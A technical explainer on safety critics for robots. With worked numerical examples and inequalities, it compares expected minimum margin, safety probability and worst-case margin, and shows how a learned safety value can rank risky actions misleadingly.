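# Expected safety margin, safety probability and worst-case margin: worked counterexamples and valid inequalities

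## What do expected margin, safety probability and worst-case margin each measure?

A safety critic is a function that takes a system's current state, such as a robot's position and speed, and returns a number indicating how far the system will stay from failure. Engineers usually train it as a neural network through reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error. The number can serve as an alarm or trigger a safety filter, which is software that overrides a planned action when the number drops too low.

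If nothing about a system is random, the safety margin of a state is naturally defined as the closest the system will come to failure from then on. If chance plays a role, for example because floors get wet or motors slip, one state has many possible futures. The expected margin is the average margin over those futures, the safety probability is the probability that the system avoids failure, and the worst-case margin is the margin in the worst future. A state can score well on one of these measures and badly on another.

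### The system and its margin

Take a robot driving along a corridor beside a wall. Time runs in steps t = 0, 1, 2 and so on. At each step the robot is in a state s(t) (its position, heading and speed), it takes an action u(t) (a steering and motor command), and it meets a disturbance w(t) (a wet patch, say, or a draught from an open door). Together these determine the next state:

s(t+1) = f(s(t), u(t), w(t))

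*A Risk-Sensitive Finite-Time Reachability Approach for Safety of Stochastic Dynamic Systems* (Chapman, Lacotte and colleagues, 2019) applies this model to systems including a stormwater pond that overflows above five feet. In the paper, the disturbance at each step is drawn independently from a finite list of values with fixed probabilities. A policy is a rule that picks the action. Once the policy is fixed, only the sequence of disturbances is random.

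The safety margin g(s) attaches a number to every state: zero or more is acceptable, below zero is failure. Suppose the robot must keep half a metre away from the wall, and let g(s) be its distance from the wall in metres, minus 0.5. At 1.5 metres the margin is +1, at half a metre it is 0 (still acceptable), and at contact it is -0.5. The margin always lies between two bounds, -b and a. Here b is 0.5, and the width of the corridor fixes a. (Much of the literature flips the sign, so that positive means failure and every minimum below turns into a maximum. Nothing of substance changes.)

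The minimum margin M is the lowest value of g along one whole trajectory. The trajectory is safe exactly when M ≥ 0. M does not measure how long a violation lasts, so a robot that brushes the wall once and a robot that leans on it for an hour both have M = -0.5.

### One lottery, three numbers

When disturbances are random, M is a random variable. The expected margin E[M] is the average of M under the fixed policy. The safety probability p is the probability that M ≥ 0, and the failure probability is q = 1 - p. The worst-case margin W is the lowest M that any allowed sequence of disturbances can produce.

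Let the robot start 1.5 metres from the wall, just before a wet patch. With probability one half the tyres grip and the robot never comes closer than it already is, so M = +1. With probability one half it skids into the wall, so M = -0.5. Then

E[M] = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (-0.5) = 0.25

while p = 0.5, q = 0.5 and W = -0.5. The robot has a positive average margin, hits the wall every other time, and fails in the worst case. All three statements are correct.

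E[M] depends on the probabilities and the size of every margin. p also depends on the probabilities, but only on the sign of M, so a small positive margin counts the same as a large one. W depends on the margins and the list of possible disturbances, but not on their probabilities, so it would still be -0.5 if the skid happened one time in a thousand. E[M] and W are in metres, and their signs are informative. p is a pure number whose sign is not, so the natural test is to compare it with a threshold. A chance constraint requires q to stay at or below a chosen level α. With α = 0.1, the wet patch fails this constraint badly.

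A safety probability also needs a time horizon. If every step carries at least a 1% chance of failure whatever came before, the chance of surviving 100 steps is at most 0.99¹⁰⁰, about 37%, and the chance of surviving 500 is below 1%. On an unlimited horizon, p can stay above zero if the system can reach some region that it never leaves. According to *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems* (2023), p is then the probability of eventually reaching that region while remaining safe. The gripping robot, which keeps its distance permanently, is in such a region.

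### Where the three readings come from

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory that treats safety as a game, uses the worst-case margin. *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets* (Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) defines a game with two players. The controller acts to keep the system out of a forbidden set of states, and the disturbance acts to push it in. The disturbance has a small advantage because it can respond to the controller's current action, though not to its future ones. The value of a state is the lowest margin when both players play optimally. If the policy is fixed, the controller has no choices left and the value is W.

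This gives a guarantee, but Chapman and colleagues point out that planning against a malicious opponent can be far too cautious, since most storms don't cause major floods and most vehicles aren't in a pursuit. The computation is also heavy. Standard solvers work on a grid of states whose size grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, put the practical limit at about six variables.

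Safety probability comes from stochastic reachability. A deterministic system's state either enters a forbidden set or doesn't, but in a stochastic system it may enter with some probability. *Probabilistic Reachability and Safety for Controlled Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (Abate, Prandini and colleagues, 2008) shows how to compute and maximise the probability of staying inside a safe set over a finite horizon. Its running example is a group of heated rooms whose temperatures must stay within a band despite random fluctuations.

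Schmid and Lygeros (2022), in *Probabilistic Reachability and Invariance Computation of Stochastic Systems using Linear Programming*, give a compact version for a fixed policy. Their method assigns each time step a 1 if the state is acceptable and a 0 if it isn't, then multiplies these values along the trajectory. The product is 1 if the trajectory never fails and 0 otherwise, so its average is p. One can compute this average backwards in time. At the last step the value is the 1 or 0 itself, and at every earlier step it is the present 1 or 0 times the average value of the next state. At the wet patch this gives 1 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0) = 0.5. The calculation doesn't use distance from the wall. Chapman and colleagues object to this because, where mild violations are inevitable, one would like to know how severe the bad ones are.

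Chance constraints fit into this tradition. *Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming* (2024), for example, minimizes an objective function over policies whose probability of staying safe over the whole horizon meets a set threshold.

The expectation comes from reinforcement learning, where the standard goal, as Ganai and colleagues state it, is a policy that maximises the expected discounted sum of rewards. Designers usually add safety by capping the expected value of a second sum, of costs. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, criticise this setup because it bounds costs only on average. A sum can also stay high despite a failure. If a robot spends ten steps at margin +1 and then touches the wall at margin -0.5, its total is 9.5 even though its minimum is -0.5.

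E[M] therefore combines the lowest-margin payoff of reachability with the averaging of reinforcement learning. Chapman and colleagues use conditional value-at-risk, which averages the trajectory's worst violation over the worst fraction of outcomes. When that fraction includes all outcomes, the result is the expected worst violation, which is E[M] with the sign flipped. As the fraction shrinks towards zero, the result approaches the worst case.

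### Learning a minimum one step at a time

A critic can't wait for the end of time to find out M, so it needs a rule that links one state to the next. For a deterministic system the rule is almost a tautology. The lowest margin from now on is either the margin now or the lowest margin from the next step on, whichever is smaller:

V(s) = min{g(s), max V(s')}

Here s' is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions the system could take. With a fixed policy there is only one action, so the maximum drops out. *CrossSafe* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) starts from this equation for a safety filter that several different two-armed robots share.

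A simple way to solve it is to guess V for every state, compute the right-hand side, use the result as the new guess, and repeat. Suppose the update is a contraction, meaning that each sweep multiplies the largest gap between any two guesses, taken over all states, by at most a fixed factor below 1. Then there is exactly one solution, and the guesses converge to it from any starting point.

The undiscounted equation has no such property. Akametalu and colleagues show this by noting that any constant below the lowest possible margin solves it. In the corridor, for example, g never goes below -0.5. If V = -2 everywhere, the minimum of g(s) and -2 is therefore -2 in every state, and the update leaves V unchanged. Starting from V = g avoids this problem, but a neural network with arbitrary initial weights doesn't start there.

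The remedy is a discount factor γ, a number below 1 that gives later events less weight. Akametalu and colleagues measured each margin as a shortfall from the highest possible value and let the shortfalls fade with time. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, then brought a discounted equation of this kind to reinforcement learning, and tested it on simulated systems with up to 18 state dimensions. This is the discounted safety Bellman equation:

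V(s) = (1 - γ) g(s) + γ min{g(s), max V(s')}

In *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021) restate it as a learning update and interpret the discount factor γ as the probability that the episode continues. If the episode stops at this step, which happens with probability 1 - γ, the value is the present margin g(s). Otherwise, the value is the smaller of g(s) and the value of what follows.

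This is a contraction because of how a change in the guess for V carries through. If the guess changes by at most δ in every state, the maximum over actions changes by at most δ, and so does the minimum with the fixed number g(s). The factor γ reduces the change to at most γδ. With γ = 0.9, the error in any starting guess falls below 1% of its original size within 44 sweeps, and with γ = 0.99, within 459.

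A robot moves deterministically from state A, with margin +1, to B, with margin +0.4, and then to C, with margin -0.5, where it hits the wall and stays. This example uses γ = 0.9 and a guess of 0 for every state.

| Sweep | V(A), where g = +1 | V(B), where g = +0.4 | V(C), where g = -0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.040 | -0.500 |
| 2 | 0.136 | -0.410 | -0.500 |
| 3 | -0.269 | -0.410 | -0.500 |

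C reaches its final value in the first sweep, 0.1 × (-0.5) + 0.9 × min{-0.5, 0} = -0.5. B reaches its final value in the second, 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × (-0.5) = -0.41, and A in the third, 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (-0.41) = -0.269. No value changes after that. Until the third sweep A looks safe, and its value even rises in the second, although the crash is certain. In *λ-Reachability*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) give this slow backward spread, one step per update, as a reason for their own method, which looks several steps ahead at once.

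The bad guess of -2 is now harmless, because the value of C after k sweeps is -0.5 - 1.5 × 0.9^k, which rises back toward -0.5 as k grows.

But the true minimum margin from A is -0.5, and the equation gives -0.269 because it mixes in part of A's own comfortable margin. The sign is still correct in this example. *Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the discounting ad hoc, and *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues, 2026) objects that some discounted formulations become contractions by changing what the value originally meant.

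So there is a discounted counterpart of M, and it needs its own name. The discounted minimum margin D comes from running the same recursion along a single trajectory:

D(t) = (1 - γ) g(s(t)) + γ min{g(s(t)), D(t+1)}

D is calculated only from the margins that one run passes through, with no maximum or average. In a deterministic system under a fixed policy, D equals the critic's value, so it is -0.269 for A, -0.41 for B and -0.5 for C. In a random system, each trajectory has its own D, just as it has its own M. For the robot at the wet patch, D = 1 if it grips, and D = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (-0.5) = -0.35 if it skids into the wall on the first step and stays there. The average of D is 0.325, while the expected margin is 0.25.

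### From certain futures to random ones

Ganai and colleagues list the 2019 work of Fisac and colleagues as handling no noise or disturbance. The argument behind the recursion needs this restriction because it assumes a single next state. Current work applies the equation more widely. Chen and colleagues train critics for a humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, in episodes that start with a random event that pushes the robot towards danger. Rao and colleagues write the equation with both random transitions and an adversarial disturbance, so it combines an average, a worst case and a minimum over time.

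Even when the theory is deterministic, the training is statistical. Tabbara and colleagues fit their critic by squared error to targets computed from recorded transitions. If the same state and action can lead to different next states, the targets vary, and the best squared-error fit is their average. A reader might therefore interpret the critic's output as an expected margin, though which average it is depends on whether the averaging happens before or after the minimum. Others may interpret the same output as a probability or, because of where the equation came from, as a guarantee.

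How much harm a wrong reading does depends on when a non-negative expected margin, a satisfied chance constraint and a non-negative worst case occur together, and on when the three quantities rank actions the same way. The rankings can differ. Suppose the robot can avoid the wet patch by going through a dry gap that always leaves it 0.6 metres from the wall, so that M = 0.1 for certain. Its safety probability is then 1 and its worst-case margin is 0.1, both better than on the wet floor. But a robot that maximises expected margin will choose the wet floor, because the expected margin is 0.25 there and only 0.1 in the gap.

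## Can the expected margin be positive when failure is likely, or negative when it is rare?

The expected margin can be positive at any failure probability below 1 and negative at any failure probability above 0. The robot at the wet patch had a positive expected margin and hit the wall half the time. With other numbers, the expected margin can be positive for a robot that fails in 99.9% of runs, or negative for a system that fails once in a million.

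The examples below are chains, systems that move randomly between states with no choices left to make. Each chain starts in a state with g = 1, moves once, and then stays where it lands. No final state has a margin above 1, so M, the lowest margin of the run, is the final state's margin.

This also makes the critic's value easy to work out. In a permanent state with margin m, the discounted safety Bellman equation gives V = m, because (1 - γ)m + γ min{m, m} = m. With γ = 0.99, the value at the start is therefore

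V = 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × E[M] = 0.01 + 0.99 E[M]

Taking the minimum for each possible next state and then averaging gives the same result here as averaging the next-state values first, because taking the minimum with g = 1 never changes a value. If γ is the chance that the episode continues, as Hsu and colleagues interpret it, the 0.01 represents episodes that stop at the start, while the margin is still 1, and this raises V slightly. But E[M] has the misleading sign in both chains below, so letting γ approach 1 doesn't correct it.

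### Nine failures in ten and a positive average

In the shallow chain, the final margin is 1 with probability 0.1 and -0.01 with probability 0.9. If margins are in metres, the robot starts one metre clear of a line that it must not cross, and nine times out of ten it ends up a centimetre over it. Then

E[M] = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (-0.01) = 0.091

V = 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.091 = 0.100

and q = 0.9. It takes a hundred of these failures to cancel one good run, and there are only nine for each.

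More generally, let the good outcome have probability ε and let every failure have depth δ. The average is ε - (1 - ε)δ, which is positive whenever δ is smaller than ε/(1 - ε). For ε = 0.001, the average is positive for any depth up to about a millimetre. If the depth is half a millimetre, the robot fails in 999 runs out of 1,000 and its expected margin is +0.0005. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, q can be arbitrarily close to 1. It can't be exactly 1, because if every run fails then M is always negative and so is its average.

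Chen and colleagues interpret the sign of the safety value as showing whether the system will stay safe, and its magnitude as the safety margin. Both interpretations are correct when only one future is possible. On the shallow chain, however, the safety value is positive even though nine runs out of ten fail. Its magnitude, about 0.1, is also far from the lowest margin in any run, which is either 1 or -0.01.

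Rao and colleagues define the safe set of a policy as the states where V is at least zero, in the limit as γ approaches 1. In that limit the shallow chain's starting value is 0.091, so the start belongs to the set. (They also prove that V never exceeds the present margin, so a state that is already in violation always has a negative value. The trouble is confined to states that haven't failed yet.)

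Their safety theorem excludes such cases by assumption, so this doesn't refute it. They consider the set of states from which some policy can avoid failure forever, whatever the disturbance, and assume that any action that might leave this set has a safety value below some fixed negative number. Suppose the start of the shallow chain offers a second action, a sure move to a permanent margin of 0.05. The start then belongs to the set, but the original gamble might leave the set and has a value of +0.100, so the assumption fails. It is hard to say how often this happens in practice. In their simulated locomotion tasks, the trained policy had an average cost of at most 0.03 per episode, so perhaps the assumption does little harm there. But whether it holds depends on the dynamics and the choice of g, so one would have to check it for each new system.

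### One failure in a hundred and a negative average

In the deep chain, the final margin is 1 with probability 0.99 and -200 with probability 0.01. Think of a battery whose margin is the number of degrees below its temperature limit. It nearly always settles one degree below the limit, but once in a hundred runs it catches fire and ends up 200 degrees above. Then

E[M] = 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (-200) = -1.01

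V = 0.01 + 0.99 × (-1.01) = -0.990

and q = 0.01. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, interpret V < 0 as meaning that the system is doomed to fail despite its best efforts. This battery has a value of almost -1 and survives 99 times out of 100.

If the margin is 1 when there is no failure, and failure has probability q, the depth of failure must exceed (1 - q)/q for the expected margin to be negative. That threshold is 99 for a failure probability of 1%, and just under a million for one in a million. The expected margin can therefore be negative for any q above zero, however small, if failures can be deep enough. Distance from a wall can't give a negative expected margin at very small q, because the robot stops at the wall. Margins for temperatures, pressures and falls can go much further below zero.

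### Choosing actions by their value

Two chains without randomness complete the set. One moves from g = 1 to a certain margin of 0.05, the other to a certain violation of -0.5. Sorted by the critic's value, the four look like this:

| Chain | E[M] | V at the start | Failure probability q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | 0.091 | 0.100 | 0.9 |
| Certain margin of 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0595 | 0 |
| Certain violation of -0.5 | -0.5 | -0.485 | 1 |
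| Deep | -1.01 | -0.990 | 0.01 |

Suppose a robot has four actions, each leading to the start of one of these chains. If it picks the action with the highest value, it enters the shallow chain and fails nine times out of ten, even though another action carries no risk. If it has only the bottom two actions, it picks certain failure over a 1% risk of failure.

Safety filters make these comparisons. Under the usual rule, which Cao and Bansal give, the filter predicts the state that a proposed action leads to and allows the action if V at that state is above a threshold of zero or slightly more. Otherwise, it uses the action with the highest value instead. The filter in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) also compares V with a threshold close to zero and switches to a fallback policy when V is too low.

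Suppose the threshold is zero and the robot proposes the action that leads to the shallow chain. That action's value is 0.100, so the filter does nothing, and the robot crosses the line in nine runs out of ten. Suppose instead that the robot proposes the deep chain and the only alternative is the certain violation. The deep chain's value is -0.990, which is below zero, so the filter substitutes the certain violation, which has a higher value, and raises the chance of failure from 1% to 100%.

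An engineer who distrusts the critic might raise the threshold for safety. With a threshold of 0.08, the filter rejects the certain margin of 0.05, because its value is only 0.0595. If the shallow chain is also available, the filter selects it instead, and the failure probability rises from 0 to 0.9. So a stricter threshold can make this kind of filter more dangerous. This seems worse to me than the missed alarm, since raising the threshold is the obvious thing to try.

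Better training wouldn't help, because every value in the table is an exact solution of the equation. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) grades a learned value function by how often its sign agrees with an exact solution computed on a grid. This test is sound when nothing is random. On these chains, a critic's sign could agree everywhere and still be misleading about the failure probability.

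Cao and Bansal address a different problem, an inaccurate model of the world. Their filter measures how far recent predictions were from what the robot then observed, and uses the lowest V among all states within that error. In one of their simulations, a car enters a slippery region where it moves 1.5 times as fast as the model expects, and the growing error makes the filter intervene early enough to avoid an obstacle. In the four-action example, each action leads predictably to its starting state, so there is no prediction error to react to when the action is chosen.

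### What the average does reveal about q

E[M] still carries some information about the failure probability. How much depends on what else one knows about the margins.

Suppose that safe runs have M between c and a, and failed runs have M between -b and -δ, with c at least zero and δ above zero. The overall average is (1 - q) times the average over safe runs, plus q times the average over failed runs. Putting in the lowest possible value for each of these averages, and then the highest, gives

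(1 - q)c - qb ≤ E[M] ≤ (1 - q)a - qδ

The left half rearranges to q(c + b) ≥ c - E[M], and the right half to q(a + δ) ≤ a - E[M]. Therefore

(c - E[M])/(c + b) ≤ q ≤ (a - E[M])/(a + δ)

These bounds on q hold for any distribution of M within those ranges, and the two chains show that they can't be tightened without further information. On the shallow chain, a = 1 and δ = 0.01, so the upper bound is 0.909/1.01 = 0.9, which is the true q. On the deep chain, c = 1 and b = 200, so the lower bound is 2.01/201 = 0.01, again the true q.

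An engineer will rarely know the ranges that well. If she knows only that safe runs have margins between 0 and 1 and failed runs have margins between -200 and -0.01, an expected margin of 0.091 is compatible with any failure probability from 0 to 0.9, and an expected margin of -1.01 with any from about 0.005 to 1.

The upper bound also shows what it would take to establish a chance constraint from the average alone. To guarantee q ≤ α, one needs

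E[M] ≥ (1 - α)a - αδ

With α = 0.1, a = 1 and δ = 0.01, the average margin must be at least 0.899, close to the largest possible value. A robot that always keeps a margin of 0.05 never fails, but its average is far below 0.899.

The same difficulty arises with a real margin from *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (Chuang, Shah and colleagues, 2026), in which a robot hand learns to move objects such as a lightbulb or a wineglass between its fingers. The margin is 0.3 metres minus the distance from the object to a fixed point at the base of the hand, and a negative margin means the hand has dropped the object. All target positions lie within about 0.2 metres of that point, and a training episode ends when the object is more than 0.5 metres from it.

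Suppose that a held object never strays beyond the range of the targets, and that a dropped one always falls until the episode ends. Safe runs then have M between 0.1 and 0.3, and failed runs have M of about -0.2. If the expected margin is exactly zero, the bounds put the drop probability between 33% (0.1/0.3) and 60% (0.3/0.5). The expected margin would have to reach 0.25 to guarantee, on its own, a drop probability of at most 10%. The object's greatest distance from the base would then have to average about 5 centimetres even if the hand never dropped anything, which rules out most of the fingertip grasps the task is about. Chuang and colleagues report drops directly. In their tests on the real hand with motion capture, a learned filter reduced the number of drops from 16 to 4.

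If the depth of failures is unknown, a weaker bound remains. M is at most a in safe runs and below zero in failed ones, so E[M] ≤ ap, and for a positive average

p ≥ E[M]/a

This is a form of the reverse Markov inequality, which uses an upper limit on a quantity to show that it can't be small too often. On the shallow chain it gives p ≥ 0.091, and the true value is 0.1. A positive expected margin means that failure isn't certain, but it implies little more unless it is close to a. If the expected margin is negative and M ≥ -b in failed runs, the same argument gives q ≥ -E[M]/b. On the deep chain this bound is 0.005, half the true probability.

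Both bounds ignore how widely the margins spread around their average. Cantelli's inequality uses the variance σ² of M, which is the average squared distance from E[M]. Write μ for E[M], assume that it is positive, and take any number u ≥ 0. In a failed run M is below zero, so μ - M + u is greater than μ + u, and its square is greater than (μ + u)². The average of that square over all runs is σ² + u², so

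q ≤ (σ² + u²)/(μ + u)²

The right side is smallest at u = σ²/μ, where it becomes

q ≤ σ²/(σ² + E[M]²)

On the shallow chain the variance is 0.1 × 0.9 × 1.01² = 0.0918, so Cantelli's inequality bounds the failure probability by 0.0918/(0.0918 + 0.0083) = 0.917. This is slightly worse than the reverse Markov bound of 0.909, which doesn't use the variance. Knowing the variance helps when margins cluster. If M has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1, with a = 1, Cantelli's inequality limits the failure probability to 3.8%, while the reverse Markov bound only limits it to 50%. For Cantelli's inequality to guarantee a failure probability of at most 1%, the mean must be almost ten standard deviations above zero.

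The critic's value doesn't include σ, so someone has to estimate it from complete runs, and they could also count the failures in those runs. The estimate can be badly wrong when failures are rare. In the deep chain, 100 runs have a 37% chance of containing no failures. The sample then has mean 1 and variance 0, from which the formula gives a failure probability of zero.

### If the depth of a violation matters

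A defender of the expected margin can object that a failure probability ignores severity. *Risk-sensitive safety analysis using Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Chapman, Bonalli and colleagues, 2021) repeats this objection. A failure probability treats a robot one centimetre over a line the same as a battery on fire. If harm is proportional to the depth of the violation, a certain violation of 0.5 does 0.5 units of harm, and a 1% chance of a violation of 200 does 2 units on average. Someone who pays for the damage over many runs has good reason to choose the certain violation. On this view, the critic ranks the bottom two chains correctly.

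But on the same view, the expected margin ranks the top two in the wrong order. The certain margin of 0.05 does no harm, while the shallow chain does an average harm of 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009. The shallow chain ranks higher only because the average offsets violations in most runs with the large clearance in the rare good ones, even though clearance in one run doesn't repair damage in another.

Counting every safe margin as zero removes the credit for clearance. Ganai and colleagues do this in their survey, where a state has zero cost unless it violates the constraint. The average is then zero exactly when failure has probability zero, and any risk, however small, gives it the sign that indicates failure. They call this expected value "not useful or well-defined" for tasks with hard constraints, since a randomised policy will probably have some chance of a violation from most states. Its size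 is still a sensible measure of average harm, but it doesn't determine q. The average is 0.009 for the shallow chain and 2 for the deep chain, while their failure probabilities are 0.9 and 0.01.

A better argument for giving credit to clearance is that the boundary's exact position may be unknown, and in that case Chapman and colleagues' 2019 paper recommends measuring distance from it. Suppose the boundary is equally likely to be 10 centimetres nearer or 10 centimetres farther away than the robot's map shows. The "certain" margin of 0.05 now fails half the time. The shallow chain fails only when the robot ends up near the boundary and the boundary is nearer than the map shows, which has probability 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The shallow chain, which the critic prefers, is therefore slightly safer. However, the expected margins are 0.091 and 0.05 whether or not the map is accurate, so the choice depends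 on the failure probability with the doubt included.

So an average can be a legitimate objective when depth measures harm, but a limit on it is not a chance constraint. Conditional value-at-risk, the average margin over the worst fraction α of runs, connects the two. Chapman and colleagues prove in the 2019 paper that if this average is on the safe side, the failure probability is at most α. Otherwise the worst fraction α would consist entirely of failures, and its average would be negative. On the shallow chain the worst 10% of runs all have M = -0.01, so the test with α = 0.1 correctly rejects it. The test is sufficient but not necessary. In the deep chain the worst 5% of runs consist of the 1% at -200 and another 4% at +1, which average -39.2, so the test with α = 0.05 rejects a system that fails only 1% of the time. That may be the right decision for a battery fire, but the rejection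 is due to the depth of the failure, not its probability.

The limit on expected total cost that is usual in reinforcement learning is also only loosely related to a chance constraint. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that such a limit can imply a chance constraint if the cost is chosen suitably, though the two are not equivalent. One suitable cost is 1 for every step in violation. Every failed run has at least one such step, so if the expected number of them is at most α, then q is at most α as well. But if the deep chain runs for 100 steps after its move, it has one violating step per run on average and a failure probability of 0.01. With α = 0.01, it therefore meets the chance constraint but exceeds the cost limit a hundredfold. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes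 the cumulative constraint as the more lenient of the two. This is true if the limit is loose enough. For example, a limit of one expected violating step per run admits a system that fails for one step in every run.

The phrase "with high probability" in a theorem can add to the confusion. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines safety as a limit on expected total cost, and notes that this guarantees nothing about individual runs. Its theorem holds with high probability over the randomness of learning, but the guarantee is still about an average. In 1,000 test runs on the shallow chain, about 900 would fail, yet the average margin would typically be more than nine standard errors above zero, so the engineer could be almost certain that the expected margin is positive.

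A designer who wants a chance constraint can impose one directly. Mestres and colleagues train policies under the condition that the expected value of a function of the whole trajectory is at most zero, and the designer chooses the function. If the function is -M, the condition requires a non-negative expected margin, which only the shallow chain has. For a chance constraint with α = 0.05, the function is 0.95 minus an indicator that equals 1 if the run stays safe and 0 if it fails. Its expected value is 0.95 - 0.1 = 0.85 on the shallow chain, which breaks the condition, and 0.95 - 0.99 = -0.04 on the deep chain, which meets it.

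## When can a critic's value be read as a probability?

A critic's value can be converted exactly into a discounted failure probability if the margin g takes only two values, one for all acceptable states and one for all failed states. If g takes more values, the critic's value also depends on how the designer scaled g, and that scale is unrelated to how often the system fails.

### The scale of the margin

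The battery that catches fire once in a hundred runs had an expected margin of -1.01, because each fire took it 200 degrees over its limit. Suppose an engineer clips the margin, so that anything below -1 counts as -1. The battery burns exactly as often as before, and q is still 0.01. But now

E[M] = 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (-1) = 0.98

Clipping can't affect the safety probability p or the worst-case margin W in this way. If r is any increasing function with r(0) = 0, replacing each margin g with r(g) changes the lowest margin along a run from M to r(M), because r preserves order. r(M) is zero or more exactly when M is, so the same runs count as safe and p doesn't change. The worst-case margin becomes r(W), which has the same sign as W. Clipping is flat below -1, so it isn't strictly increasing, but the argument still holds because the clipping function never decreases and keeps negative numbers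 negative. The average of r(M), however, generally differs from r(E[M]), and the two can have opposite signs.

The designer can usually choose the sign of the expected margin by multiplying only the negative margins by a factor k. The battery's expected margin becomes 0.99 - 2k, which is positive for k below 0.495. For the robot that ends up a centimetre over the line nine times out of ten, it becomes 0.1 - 0.009k, which is negative for k above about 11. This works for any system that can both fail and have a positive margin. Changing metres to centimetres doesn't affect the sign, because it multiplies positive and negative margins by the same factor.

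When a margin combines several constraints, it is easy to flip the sign of its expected value by accident, just by changing units. Let g be the smaller of a robot's clearance in metres and its motor's distance below a temperature limit in degrees, and let M be the lowest value of g in a run. In 90% of runs, the lowest clearance is 0.5 metres and the motor peaks 10 degrees below the limit, so M = 0.5. In the other 10%, the motor peaks 10 degrees above the limit, so M = -10. The expected margin is 0.45 - 1 = -0.55. If the engineer records temperature in hundreds of degrees instead, then for the same robot behaviour M is 0.1 in the good runs and -0.1 in the bad ones, and the expected margin is +0.08.

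### Margins with two values

Now let g be a in every acceptable state and -b in every failed one, with a and b both positive. The discounted safety Bellman equation then simplifies. In a failed state, no value can be lower than -b, so the minimum is -b and V = -b. In an acceptable state, no value can be higher than a, so the minimum with g has no effect and

V(s) = (1 - γ)a + γE[V(s')]

Averaging before or after taking the minimum therefore gives the same result. Substituting V = a - (a + b)F into the equation gives F = 1 in failed states and F(s) = γE[F(s')] in acceptable ones.

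Let τ be the failure time, the first step at which g is below zero, or infinity if that never happens. Seen from an acceptable state, failure is one step further away than it is from the next state, so E[γ^τ] satisfies the same two conditions as F (with γ^τ = 0 when τ is infinite). The equation has only one solution, because the update is a contraction. Therefore

V = a - (a + b)E[γ^τ]

The discounted failure probability, E[γ^τ], is the probability of failing before the episode stops, if γ is again the chance that the episode continues at each step.

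V is positive exactly when the discounted failure probability, E[γ^τ], is below a/(a + b). This cut-off is 1/2 when b = a and 1% when b = 99a, so choosing the penalty for failure also sets a risk level. For V to be positive exactly when the discounted failure probability is below α, the designer needs b = a(1 - α)/α, which is 9a for α = 10% and 999a for α = 0.1%.

This explains the misleading signs of the two random chains, since both have two-valued margins. For the robot, a = 1 and b = 0.01, so V is positive whenever the discounted failure probability is below 99%, even if it is 90%. For the battery, b = 200 and the cut-off is just under 0.5%, so V is negative even if the probability is only 1%. Each sign correctly shows whether the probability is below the cut-off, but nobody chose either cut-off deliberately.

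Using one pair of values for every system fixes the ranking. The table recomputes the four chains with γ = 0.99:

| Chain | q | V, original margins | V, margins +1 and -1 | V, margins +1 and -99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain margin of 0.05 | 0 | 0.0595 | 1 | 1 |
| Deep | 0.01 | -0.990 | 0.980 | 0.01 |
| Shallow | 0.9 | 0.100 | -0.782 | -88.1 |
| Certain violation of -0.5 | 1 | -0.485 | -0.98 | -98 |

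In the last two columns, the order agrees with the failure probabilities. A stricter threshold is now safer, because a higher V always means a lower discounted failure probability. The designer can keep the margins at +1 and -1 and require V to exceed 1 - 2α (0.98 for α = 0.01) instead of making the penalty larger.

Neither choice makes a small risk easier to estimate. With margins of +1 and -99, V ranges over 100 units but differs by only one unit between no risk and a 1% risk. A neural network's estimate of V can't distinguish the two if its error is 1% of its output range.

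The tidiest choice is to give acceptable states 1 and failed states 0, so that

V = 1 - E[γ^τ]

Here 0 marks failure, contrary to the usual convention, and V is never negative. The filter therefore has to allow only actions with V ≥ 1 - α, because a threshold of 0 would allow every action.

This V can overestimate the safety probability p but never underestimates it. A run that fails contributes γ^τ ≤ 1 to the average, so E[γ^τ] ≤ q and V ≥ p. As γ approaches 1, γ^τ approaches 1 for every finite τ, and V falls towards p, sometimes slowly. For a robot with a 1% chance of failing at each step, p = 0, but F = E[γ^τ] satisfies F = γ(0.01 + 0.99F), so V = 1 − F is about 0.50 for γ = 0.99, 0.09 for γ = 0.999 and 0.01 for γ = 0.9999. With more than two margin values, V gives only bounds on E[γ^τ].

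### Reachability estimation functions

Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, build this idea into a training method. Their reachability estimation function is q, the probability that a run contains at least one violation. They take the highest value along each run of an indicator that equals 1 in a violation and 0 otherwise, and average it over runs. They prove that the function at a state is the larger of the indicator at that state and the function's average at the next state. Exchanging a maximum and an average is normally invalid, but it works here because the maximum is 1 whatever follows if the indicator is 1, and equals the average if the indicator is 0.

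In their 2024 survey, Ganai and colleagues list as a limitation of the field that probabilistic methods can use Hamilton-Jacobi reachability only with a cost "redefined in a binary manner". They also note that a binary cost is convenient because it makes the literature's two discounted safety equations identical, although these generally have different solutions. One equation multiplies the next value by γ before comparing it with the present cost, and the other is the discounted safety Bellman equation.

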